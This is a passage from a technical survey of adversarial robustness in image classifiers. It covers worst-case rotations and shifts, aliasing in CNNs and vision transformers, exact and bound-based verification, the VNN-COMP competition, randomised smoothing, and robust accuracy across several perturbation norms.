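The equivariant design helps little without augmentation, presumably because a guarantee for 90-degree turns doesn't cover a 10-degree turn. The last row is more surprising, because training with the gradient attack produced the most robust network in the table even though the attack is a poor test. Training seems to need perturbations that are harder than average, but not necessarily the worst ones. The scores with a penalty may be slightly too high, because its strength was chosen by grid accuracy on the test set, but the method did well over a wide range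 of strengths.

A two-part system first predicts how the image has moved, then undoes the movement before classifying it. It scored up to 84.31% on the CIFAR-10 grid when it subtracted the predicted movement from the attacker's settings and transformed the original image by the remainder. A deployed classifier can't do this because it receives only the altered image. When the system had to transform the altered image a second time, its best score was 44.88%.

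Robustness to rotations and translations reduces clean accuracy much less than L-infinity robustness, and Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one family of rotated and shifted versions, and all members of a family have the same label. A classifier can then assign one label to the whole family without losing any accuracy. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest loss on unmodified images. L-infinity balls don't divide images into separate families, because one ball can overlap another whose centre has a different label.

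The experiments partly support this. On SVHN, where the digits already appear at various angles, worst-of-ten training with a penalty raised grid accuracy from 18.85% to 92.71% and clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13%. On CIFAR-10, the same method lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Networks trained for L-infinity robustness

Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks did not make networks robust to rotations and translations. Engstrom and colleagues tested two such networks on the grid.

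| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Worst shift | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Worst rotation | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Worst rotation and shift | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

The apparent three-point gain from L-infinity training on the CIFAR-10 grid isn't reliable. The order reverses in the border-filling experiments, where the ordinary network scores 8.08% and the L-infinity-trained network 7.20%. On MNIST, L-infinity training made the network far more sensitive to shifts but barely changed its accuracy under rotations.

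They conclude that robustness to one kind of perturbation is largely independent of robustness to the other. The MNIST shift result suggests that the two actually conflict, as Tramèr and Boneh prove for artificial data, but it comes from a single network on the simplest dataset.

They also added an L-infinity attack on top of a rotation and shift of the same image. The losses in accuracy roughly added up. For instance, if the L-infinity attack alone lowered a classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the spatial attack alone lowered it by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50. This can't hold once accuracy is close to zero. A classifier's separate scores on the two kinds of perturbation therefore overstate its robustness to an attacker who can use both at once.

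### Earlier measures: the smallest fooling transformation

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) with the first evidence that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Manitest* measures how far an image has to move before the classifier's prediction changes, rather than counting failures within a fixed range. This measure is similar to the distance r for norm-limited perturbations.

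This requires a single scale for angles, shifts and changes of size. The L2 distance between the two images is a poor choice because it stops growing once the object no longer overlaps its old position. Take one white pixel on a black background. Moving it by one pixel gives an L2 distance of √2, and so does moving it by ten. Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the small L2 changes along the shortest path of transformed images that leads from the original to the final one. Moving the white pixel one place at a time gives a path of length √2 for one step and 10√2 for ten. The score for an image I and a classifier f is

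$$\Delta(I) = \min_{\tau}\frac{d(\text{no change},\,\tau)}{\|I\|_2}\quad\text{such that } f(I_\tau)\neq f(I)$$

where I<sub>τ</sub> is the image after transformation τ and d is the length of the shortest path. A classifier's overall score is the average over many images.

The search also uses a grid, with steps of half a pixel and nine degrees in the experiments. It tries transformations in order of increasing distance from the unmodified image and stops at the first one that changes the label. In the experiments it always found one, because the transformations could be any size. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but is manageable for up to about six.

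Fawzi and Frossard found that two classifiers with similar accuracy could differ in this score, and that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, were more robust when they had more layers. Training data also had a large effect. On handwritten digits, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) trained on transformed images scored higher than convolutional networks trained without them.

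Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, kept the definition and replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool, which was fast enough for ImageNet:

1. Pick a rival label, and find the pixel changes that would most quickly reduce the correct label's lead over it.
2. Find the small transformation that comes closest to producing those changes.
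3. Apply it, and repeat until the label changes.
4. Do the same for the other likely labels and keep the shortest result.

ManiFool changes the predictions of ImageNet networks with transformations so small that they are sometimes imperceptible. However, the transformation it returns isn't necessarily the smallest that fools the network, so it can overestimate robustness. Engstrom and colleagues raise this objection, citing the many low peaks in the loss that caused their own gradient attack to fail. They also find path length harder to interpret than degrees and pixels.

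Neither average can be converted into robust accuracy. If one classifier has fooling distances of 0.1 and 0.9 on two images and another has 0.5 on both, their averages are equal, but at a budget of 0.3 the first is robust on one image and the second on both. Both measures also define failure as a change in the classifier's prediction.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Downsampling makes convolutional networks sensitive to shifts. The filters are the same everywhere, so moving the object moves the filter outputs by the same amount. But networks repeatedly discard part of these outputs, typically by keeping every second value in each direction, to reduce computation and combine information from larger areas.

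Suppose a row of outputs is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same positions give 1, 1, 1. This effect, called aliasing, gives the later layers completely different numbers for the same pattern. A network that halves its resolution five times is guaranteed to keep the same values only when the image shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels.

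One of the two main fixes is to blur the outputs before discarding any. Averaging each value with its neighbour turns both rows into 0.5 throughout, so it no longer matters which positions the network keeps. The other fix, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), uses the values to choose which positions to keep. If the network keeps the set with the larger values, it gets 1, 1, 1 in both cases.

This problem is worse in a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Shifting it by exactly one patch width preserves most of the patches but moves them, which changes their position encodings, the numbers that the network usually adds to each patch based on its place in the image. *ViT-VS* (2025) attributes such networks' lack of rotation invariance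 to the same two features, patches and fixed position encodings. Its system, which steers a robot by camera, compensates by comparing four versions of the image, rotated in 90-degree steps, and using the best match.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a vision transformer called XCiT to remove these causes. Their version has no position encodings and filters out fine detail before each downsampling step. It also temporarily raises the resolution around each nonlinear operation (such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), because these operations create detail too fine for the existing pixel spacing. XCiT was a convenient starting point because its attention layers, which combine information from different patches, multiply pairs of feature channels and add up the products over all positions. This sum stays the same when all the features shift together.

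### Worst-case shifts on vision transformers

Michaeli and Soudry measured the worst-case ImageNet accuracy of a network in two sizes, Nano and Small, using two grids of 169 shifts each. One grid covers every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, and the other covers shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps. Both use wrap-around (cyclic) shifts, so no content is lost.

| Network | Clean | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel-grid shift |
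|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| XCiT-Small with APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

A six-pixel shift is less than 3% of the width of these images, so newer designs are still vulnerable to small translations. Average results again understate this weakness. The unmodified XCiT-Small's prediction stayed the same on 91.4% of images under one random whole-pixel shift, but its accuracy fell by 11 points under the worst of 169 shifts.

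APS makes networks exactly invariant to whole-pixel wrap-around shifts, so they lose no accuracy on the first grid. The second grid overstates their robustness because any two of its shifts that differ by whole pixels must produce the same answer. That leaves only four distinct cases: no shift, half a pixel across, half a pixel down, and both. XCiT-Small still loses 3.1 points on these four cases. Michaeli and Soudry expect APS networks to lose more under arbitrary fractional shifts.

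Real cameras don't wrap images around, so two further tests used more realistic shifts on the XCiT-Small versions and three other vision transformers. One moves the cropping window by up to six pixels, so some content leaves the picture and new content enters. The other shifts the image by up to one pixel in steps of a sixth of a pixel, with bilinear interpolation. The alias-free network had the highest worst-case accuracy in both tests. A plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy when the cropping window moved, but under the fractional shifts it surprisingly did better than the designs that mix in convolutional features.

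The alias-free version of XCiT-Small took 487 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the standard version. The alias-free design's invariance is also inexact, because the standard nonlinear operations still let through a little aliasing. Replacing them with polynomials raised the Nano version's consistency to nearly 100% but lowered its clean accuracy to 65.8%. None of these tests included rotations.

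### Rotation tests of newer models

Recent work on large image models tends to use fixed rotations. These models typically include an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, get their visual input from such encoders.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether these features encode how far an image has been rotated. A linear classifier predicted the rotation angle from the features of a handwritten character and a rotated copy. Its accuracy was 78.3% with features from the SigLIP encoder, 83.1% with CLIP, 83.3% with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL and 93.3% with DINOv2, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The features therefore contain information about the angle, but the paper finds that vision-language models fail to use it.

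A large rotation can make an encoder's features much less useful. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a linear classifier used DINOv2 features to label which object each part of an image belongs to, and was scored by overlap with the correct regions, with a maximum of 1. Rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.456, while a wrap-around shift lowered it only to 0.760. These results can't be compared with the grid scores because the task isn't classification and 90 degrees is far outside the usual 30-degree range. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) also measures performance under preset changes, including rotation by a specified angle, for CLIP models.

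None of these three papers searches for the worst-case rotation angle. Grid-search results for rotations on current vision-language models are hard to find and may not exist.

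## Proofs that no allowed perturbation succeeds

A verifier is a program that runs a certification method. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a perturbation that fools the network for each image. An incomplete verifier is faster but leaves some images undecided, which count as failures when computing certified accuracy.

### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a complete verifier for ReLU networks. Mixed-integer programming is a standard way to solve linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. An L-infinity ball fits this form easily because it only sets a lower and an upper limit on each pixel value. The network's weighted sums are also linear, so only the ReLU units need whole-number variables.

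Suppose a unit receives a value z between l and u and outputs y = max(z, 0). The verifier adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

$$y \ge 0 \qquad y \ge z \qquad y \le u\,a \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

The conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. A solver looks for pixel values inside the ball that give some wrong label a higher score than the correct one. If no values satisfy all the conditions, no adversarial example exists for that image.

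A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ combinations, but most units don't need a switch. If u is at most 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l is at least 0, it always outputs z. Tjeng and colleagues tested a small convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. On average, only 121 units per image could have inputs on either side of zero and so needed a switch. For at least half of the images, the solver reached an answer without exploring any combinations. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

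The network's robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. PGD gave an upper bound of 95.89%, so it missed adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 images. An earlier incomplete method gave a lower bound of 94.18%, which left 144 robust images without a proof. The table also includes networks of the same design trained and tested at larger budgets.

| L-infinity budget | Clean | Under PGD | Exact | Earlier proof |
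|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

Both errors grow with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.4, PGD overestimates robust accuracy by almost 10 percentage points and the earlier proof underestimates it by 13.5. PGD was most likely to fail to find an existing perturbation that fools the network when the smallest such perturbation was close to the budget. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack might have failed on fewer images.

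All four networks had been trained to make proofs easier. When Tjeng and colleagues verified a network of the same design trained on PGD attacks instead, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. About 546 units per image needed a switch, and 3% of the images were still undecided after 20 minutes each. That network's robust accuracy at 0.1 lies between 92.79% and 95.79%, so it could be higher or lower than the other network's 95.62%.

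### Bound propagation

The limits l and u come from bound propagation, which computes ranges of possible values layer by layer through the network. The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.3, and each can change by up to 0.1. A unit computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which is 0.2 for the original image.

- The lowest value of z is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.
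- The highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- After the ReLU, the interval from −0.1 to 0.5 becomes 0 to 0.5.

These limits are exact, but the limits computed for the next layer can be loose. Suppose another unit computes z − 0.1, so its output lies between 0 and 0.4. The network's score is the z unit's output minus the other unit's output plus 0.1, and the label is correct when the score is positive. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest output of the z unit with the highest output of the other and gives a minimum score of 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the proof fails. But no image can produce that combination, because the z unit's output is never smaller than the other's. The true score is never below 0.1, so the image is robust.

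Linear bounds keep track of how a unit's output depends on its input. If a unit's input z can be on either side of zero, its output lies on or below the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. (The four conditions above imply the same bound if the switch can take any value between 0 and 1.) In the example, linear bounds raise the guaranteed minimum score from −0.3 to about 0.03, which is enough for a proof. Splitting the problem into two cases, with the second unit either on or off, gives the exact minimum of 0.1. This splitting, called branch and bound, makes an incomplete method complete, but each unit split can double the number of cases.

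Tight limits also speed up exact verification. Tjeng and colleagues computed intervals first and used a slower method only for units whose interval still included zero. When they replaced each unit's limits with a symmetric pair, such as −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −0.1 and 0.5, the average time per image on the small MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 77 minutes.

In a deep network the looseness accumulates, so certified accuracy can be far below the true robust accuracy. On small MNIST networks, the best incomplete method that Tjeng and colleagues compared could prove robustness to less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For example, a network robust up to a budget of 0.1 could be proved robust only up to about 0.05.

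Certified training reduces this problem by teaching the network to keep its bounds tight, but the resulting network is often less accurate. Wong and colleagues, who developed one such method, reported that many of their networks' weights became exactly zero. Two 2026 papers try to recover some of the accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses teachers that withstand attacks but need not have proofs of robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses the same seven-layer convolutional design for teacher and student. It tests CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and 8/255 with both a verifier and AutoAttack, which give a lower and an upper bound, respectively, on each network's robust accuracy.

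At 8/255, Lipschitz-based methods have long had better results than ReLU networks with certified training, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves this setting out of its comparison for that reason. Lipschitz-based methods limit how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. If no score can change by more than K times the size of the perturbation, and the top label's score leads every other by at least m, then no perturbation smaller than m/(2K) can change the answer. The proof takes almost no computation, but the limit restricts what the network can learn.

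### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task has a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the July 2025 results for seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of tasks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first, followed by NeuralSAT, which uses techniques from solvers for logic puzzles, and then PyRAT. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

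The competition scores rank verifiers and aren't certified accuracies, because the organisers don't use random test images. For two CIFAR-100 networks, the team that proposed the tasks removed the images on which a basic verifier could prove robustness. For two vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the team also removed most images on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. The remaining tasks are mostly those on which a simple proof and a strong attack both fail.

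The vision transformers in the competition are also still small. They have only two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and roughly 60% clean accuracy, and their tasks use an L-infinity budget of 1/255. The competition includes an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow changes to only a single pixel.

A verifier can contain bugs, so a claimed proof may be wrong. In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of tasks test for false proofs. One contains adversarial examples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so any claimed proof on these tasks probably indicates a bug. The other translates 100 random 3SAT puzzles with known answers into ReLU networks.

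### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original "base" classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker can perturb the image before that label can change, without analysing the network's layers.

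The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Suppose the base classifier gives the top label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then keeps that label for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The proof finds the worst possible base classifier:

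1. Fix a perturbation δ. It moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the share of copies with the top label may fall.
2. Among all base classifiers with share p at the original image, the one whose share falls most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ.
3. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Moving towards it by ‖δ‖₂ lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹.
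4. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no base classifier can lose its majority within that distance.

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the certified L2 radius is about 0.58, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. But the largest L-infinity ball inside that L2 ball has a radius of only 0.58/55.4, or about 2.7/255, far below the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Covering that budget would require a certified L2 radius of 1.74.

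Gaussian smoothing suits L2 perturbations because the noise is distributed equally in all directions. Cohen and colleagues proved that if only p is known about the base classifier, the perturbations that can be ruled out form exactly an L2 ball of radius R. Ruling out any perturbation outside this ball requires knowing more about the base classifier.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues guess the top label from 100 noisy copies of the image, run the classifier on another 100,000 to estimate p, and use a cautious lower limit in the formula. If 99,000 of those 100,000 copies get the guessed label, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of false certificates on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is at most about ten.

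The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ. This maximum explains the zeros in the table below, which shows the certified accuracy of four smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Noise σ | Clean | L2 0.25 | L2 0.5 | L2 0.75 | L2 1.0 | L2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
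| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise noisier images. The best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.5 is 14%, so this conversion cannot certify more than 14% accuracy for any of these classifiers at L-infinity 8/255.

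On ImageNet, smoothing's best certified accuracy was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. These scores come from 500 images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. In 2019 no other certified method worked on full-size ImageNet images. Smoothing did because its base classifier can be a network of any size and design, but certifying one image took 110 seconds.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the guarantee holds only if every prediction is made by majority vote. When too few copies agree, the voting procedure returns no prediction. On ImageNet, this happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and for 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit this. A perturbation just inside the certified radius can make the vote so close that the procedure usually returns no prediction, although the true majority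 never changes.

The certified radius can also be much smaller than the true radius, because the proof uses no information about the base classifier except p. Suppose the base classifier gives the wrong label in a band of images centred on the test image and the right label everywhere else. If the band contains 49% of the noisy copies, p is 0.51 and the certified radius is only 0.025σ. But moving the image never increases the share of copies in the band, so the majority label is right everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

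Later methods certify more images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, compared with 32% for Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, it reports 32.7%, compared with their 29%. The method's clean accuracy is also higher, at 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. A proof at 0.75 also covers the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, so the method's certified accuracy there is at least 44.3%.

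However, its results can't all come from Cohen's formula. The paper reports 8.52% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. At that σ, the formula can certify a radius of at most 0.95 with 100,000 copies, and reaching 2.0 would take about 10¹⁶. The method must therefore use a different certificate, and the comparison depends on that certificate being correct.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than every method in a 2023 survey, at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. On ImageNet, only methods that use diffusion models (a kind of generative network) did better, and the paper's method is 9 to 12 times faster than those. The survey is three years older than the paper, so it remains unclear which method is now best on CIFAR-10.

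### Proofs for rotations and translations

A proof for rotations has to cover every angle in the range, including those that a grid search skips. As the angle changes, each pixel of the rotated image takes its value from a point that moves along an arc through the original. The weights in bilinear interpolation depend on products of the sine and cosine of the angle, and the four pixels being averaged change whenever the point crosses into a new square. Each pixel's value is therefore a curved function of the angle, with kinks, which a verifier for linear conditions can't handle directly.

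Balunović and colleagues (2019) split the range of rotation angles into pieces and bound the pixel values over each piece. They need to split it because, over the full range from −30 to 30 degrees, a pixel 15 places from the centre moves along an arc almost 16 pixels long, so in a picture of a digit its value could be anything from black to white. Over one degree, the arc is only 0.26 pixels long, and the value can change by at most 0.37.

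That is still about six times as wide as the 16/255 range that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. Narrowing the range to 16/255 for every pixel at that distance could take about 350 pieces. Also allowing shifts of up to 3 pixels, divided equally finely, would multiply this by 96 for each direction and give over three million combinations.

These figures are for the sharpest possible edges. In plain areas of the image, pixel values hardly change. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) notes that methods built for norm balls, which allow the same change everywhere, don't capture this unevenness. Using a separate interval for each pixel also ignores that all the pixels rotate together. The proof must then cover images in which each pixel comes from a different angle, and it may fail because of an image that no rotation can produce.

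*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* describes existing deterministic verifiers as far too slow to use during training, because bounding the rotated images takes a lot of computation even before the network is run. Most newer work instead applies randomised smoothing to the transformation's parameters (Fischer and colleagues, 2020; Li and colleagues, 2021). The classifier rotates the image by many random angles and takes a majority vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 degrees and 99% of the copies get the same label, the certified range is about 35 degrees in either direction.

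This calculation assumes that rotating an image by 20 degrees and then by 10 gives the same result as rotating it by 30. The results differ for real images because each rotation interpolates the pixels again and loses content at the corners. A valid proof must allow for this difference, which makes the certified range smaller.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* calls these smoothing methods unsound because they can label an unsafe range as robust. They are unsound in the strict sense, but the chance of such an error is known and can be made very small.

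Another approach puts the transformation inside the network. One set of VNN-COMP tasks attaches a generative network, trained to produce sheared digits, to the front of an MNIST classifier. The verifier can use its ordinary methods on the combined network, but the proof covers only the images the generative network produces, which may differ from exact shears. Another set of tasks tests whether small camera movements change how a network classifies indoor scenes. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) compares methods for rotation, translation and scaling on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and applies its own GeoRobust method to large ImageNet networks under all three transformations combined.

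The grid results of Engstrom and colleagues have no matching proofs, which matters most for their more robust networks. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst of ten transformations scores 69.17% on the grid, but this is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and without a proof the lower bound remains 0%.

### How wide the gap is

Proved accuracy can differ from accuracy under attack because the proof is loose, the attack is weak or the networks are different. Testing the same network both ways rules out a difference between networks. The table gives Tjeng and colleagues' bounds for five networks, with the MNIST budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

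| Network and L-infinity budget | Clean | Proved | Upper bound | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, certified training, 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0 |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training, 0.1 | 99.04% | 92.79% | 95.79% | 3.00 points |
| MNIST, fully connected, certified training, 0.1 | 95.82% | 69.19% | 85.64% | 16.45 points |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified training, 2/255 | 60.86% | 49.80% | 50.16% | 0.36 points |
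| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training, 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.40% | 22.71% | 0.31 points |

Results for the third network show that certified training helps mainly with the kind of proof it was designed for. The verifier built by the network's developers proved that no allowed perturbation succeeds on 372 of the images for which the mixed-integer solver ran out of time. Combining the two sets of proofs image by image, as with attacks, reduces the undecided share from 16.45% to about 12.7%.

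For the last network, the proof and the attack give nearly the same robust accuracy, but that accuracy is low. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues, from about the same time, scores 44.04% under AutoAttack at almost the same budget, 21.6 points above the 22.40% proved for the residual network. Incomplete proofs can account for at most 0.3 points of this difference. The other 21.3 points are the gap between the two networks' upper bounds from attacks, so they reflect a difference between the models, unless AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of Madry's network.

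For L2, it is less clear how much of the gap comes from the proof and how much from the model. The best smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 43% at a budget of 0.5, while the RobustBench record under AutoAttack is 87.28%. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is only 66%, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than that, so at least 21 points of the 44-point gap come from the model. The other 23 could come from a proof that underestimates robustness, from further weaknesses of the model or from both. RobustBench can't narrow this down, because its rules exclude classifiers with random components.

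## The same classifiers under different budgets, norms and transformations

A published robust accuracy usually covers one norm and one budget. To find out how much the result depends on that choice, Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers and ten ImageNet classifiers under four norms and a wide range of budgets. Besides L2 and L-infinity, they tested L1, the sum of the sizes of the changes, and L0, the number of changed values. They used 1,000 images for each classifier and norm.

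### One attack run for a whole curve

AutoAttack searches for a perturbation of each image that fools the classifier within a fixed budget, so a robustness curve requires a separate run for every point. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. These attacks return the size of the smallest perturbation found for each image, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every budget.

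One of their attacks is a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts the budget for each image as it goes:

1. Estimate the distance to the decision boundary as if the boundary were flat, and use it as the first budget.
2. Take a gradient step and move the image back inside the budget if it has left.
3. If the image now fools the classifier, shrink the budget towards the smallest fooling perturbation so far. Otherwise, expand it.
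4. Repeat for up to 500 steps, with smaller and smaller budget changes, and return the smallest fooling perturbation.

An attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so the curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. To tighten it, Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks with restarts and different target labels, and kept the smallest distance for each image. Their combinations used 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image (a query is one forward or backward pass through the network). They chose the combinations on 17 of the networks and checked them on the other 13.

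At the usual budgets, the 12,000-query combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 networks under L2, 20 under L1 and 13 under L-infinity. The largest improvement under L2 was on an ImageNet network, whose accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 check networks. AutoAttack used at most 7,566 queries per image, so the 12,000-query combination had a larger computation budget. But under L2, even the 4,000-query combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 check networks.

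Under L2, the new attacks improve on AutoAttack almost entirely on networks trained under L-infinity. They lower the scores of these networks by up to 1.5 points, so AutoAttack slightly overestimates their robustness under L2. On the eight CIFAR-10 networks trained in other ways, the two L2 scores differ by at most 0.1 points. Because the new attacks all rely on gradients, they would overestimate the robustness of a classifier with masked gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

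### Scores under three norms

The table gives AutoAttack scores for five of the CIFAR-10 networks, each named after its paper's first author. The last was trained against all three norms at once, using the method Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

| Network | Training norm | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
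| Cui | L-infinity | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| Rade, first | L-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| Rade, second | L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Jiang | L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini | All three | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The two Rade networks give the clearest comparison because they have the same design. The L2-trained network scored 11.4 points higher than the other under L2 and 37.8 points higher under L1, but 13.5 points lower under L-infinity. Two other networks, trained under L0, scored 0% under L-infinity and at most 7.4% under L2.

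Union accuracy over the three norms can't exceed a network's lowest score, so it is at most 10.3% for Cui, 43.1% for the second Rade network and 35.5% for Maini. The second Rade network has the highest limit and was trained under L2 alone. Its union accuracy could still be much lower than 43.1%, since it may misclassify different images under L1 and L-infinity.

Cui's network scores 3.1 points higher under L2 than under L-infinity, but this doesn't show that it resists L2 perturbations better, because researchers chose the two budgets separately. A larger L2 budget would lower the same network's L2 score, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

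On CIFAR-10, 18 of the 20 networks have higher robust accuracy under L2 than under L-infinity perturbations, whereas all ten ImageNet networks have lower. Much of this reversal probably comes from the budgets, because the L2 budget is relatively larger on ImageNet. It is about half the radius an L2 ball would need to contain the L-infinity ball, compared with less than a third on CIFAR-10.

All ten ImageNet networks had L-infinity training, yet their scores under the other norms vary enormously.

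| Network | L1, 40 | L2, 3.0 | L-infinity, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 8.6% | 6.5% | 45.2% |
| Debenedetti | 36.0% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Singh, first | 40.9% | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| Salman, second | 3.0% | 2.2% | 39.1% |

The Chen and Debenedetti networks are within a point of each other under L-infinity, well inside the sampling error of about three points for 1,000 images. They are 21 points apart under L2 and more than 27 apart under L1. The training norm can't explain these gaps, so the cause must be something else, such as the network design or other details of training. A user who compared the two networks only by their L-infinity scores would not see these differences.

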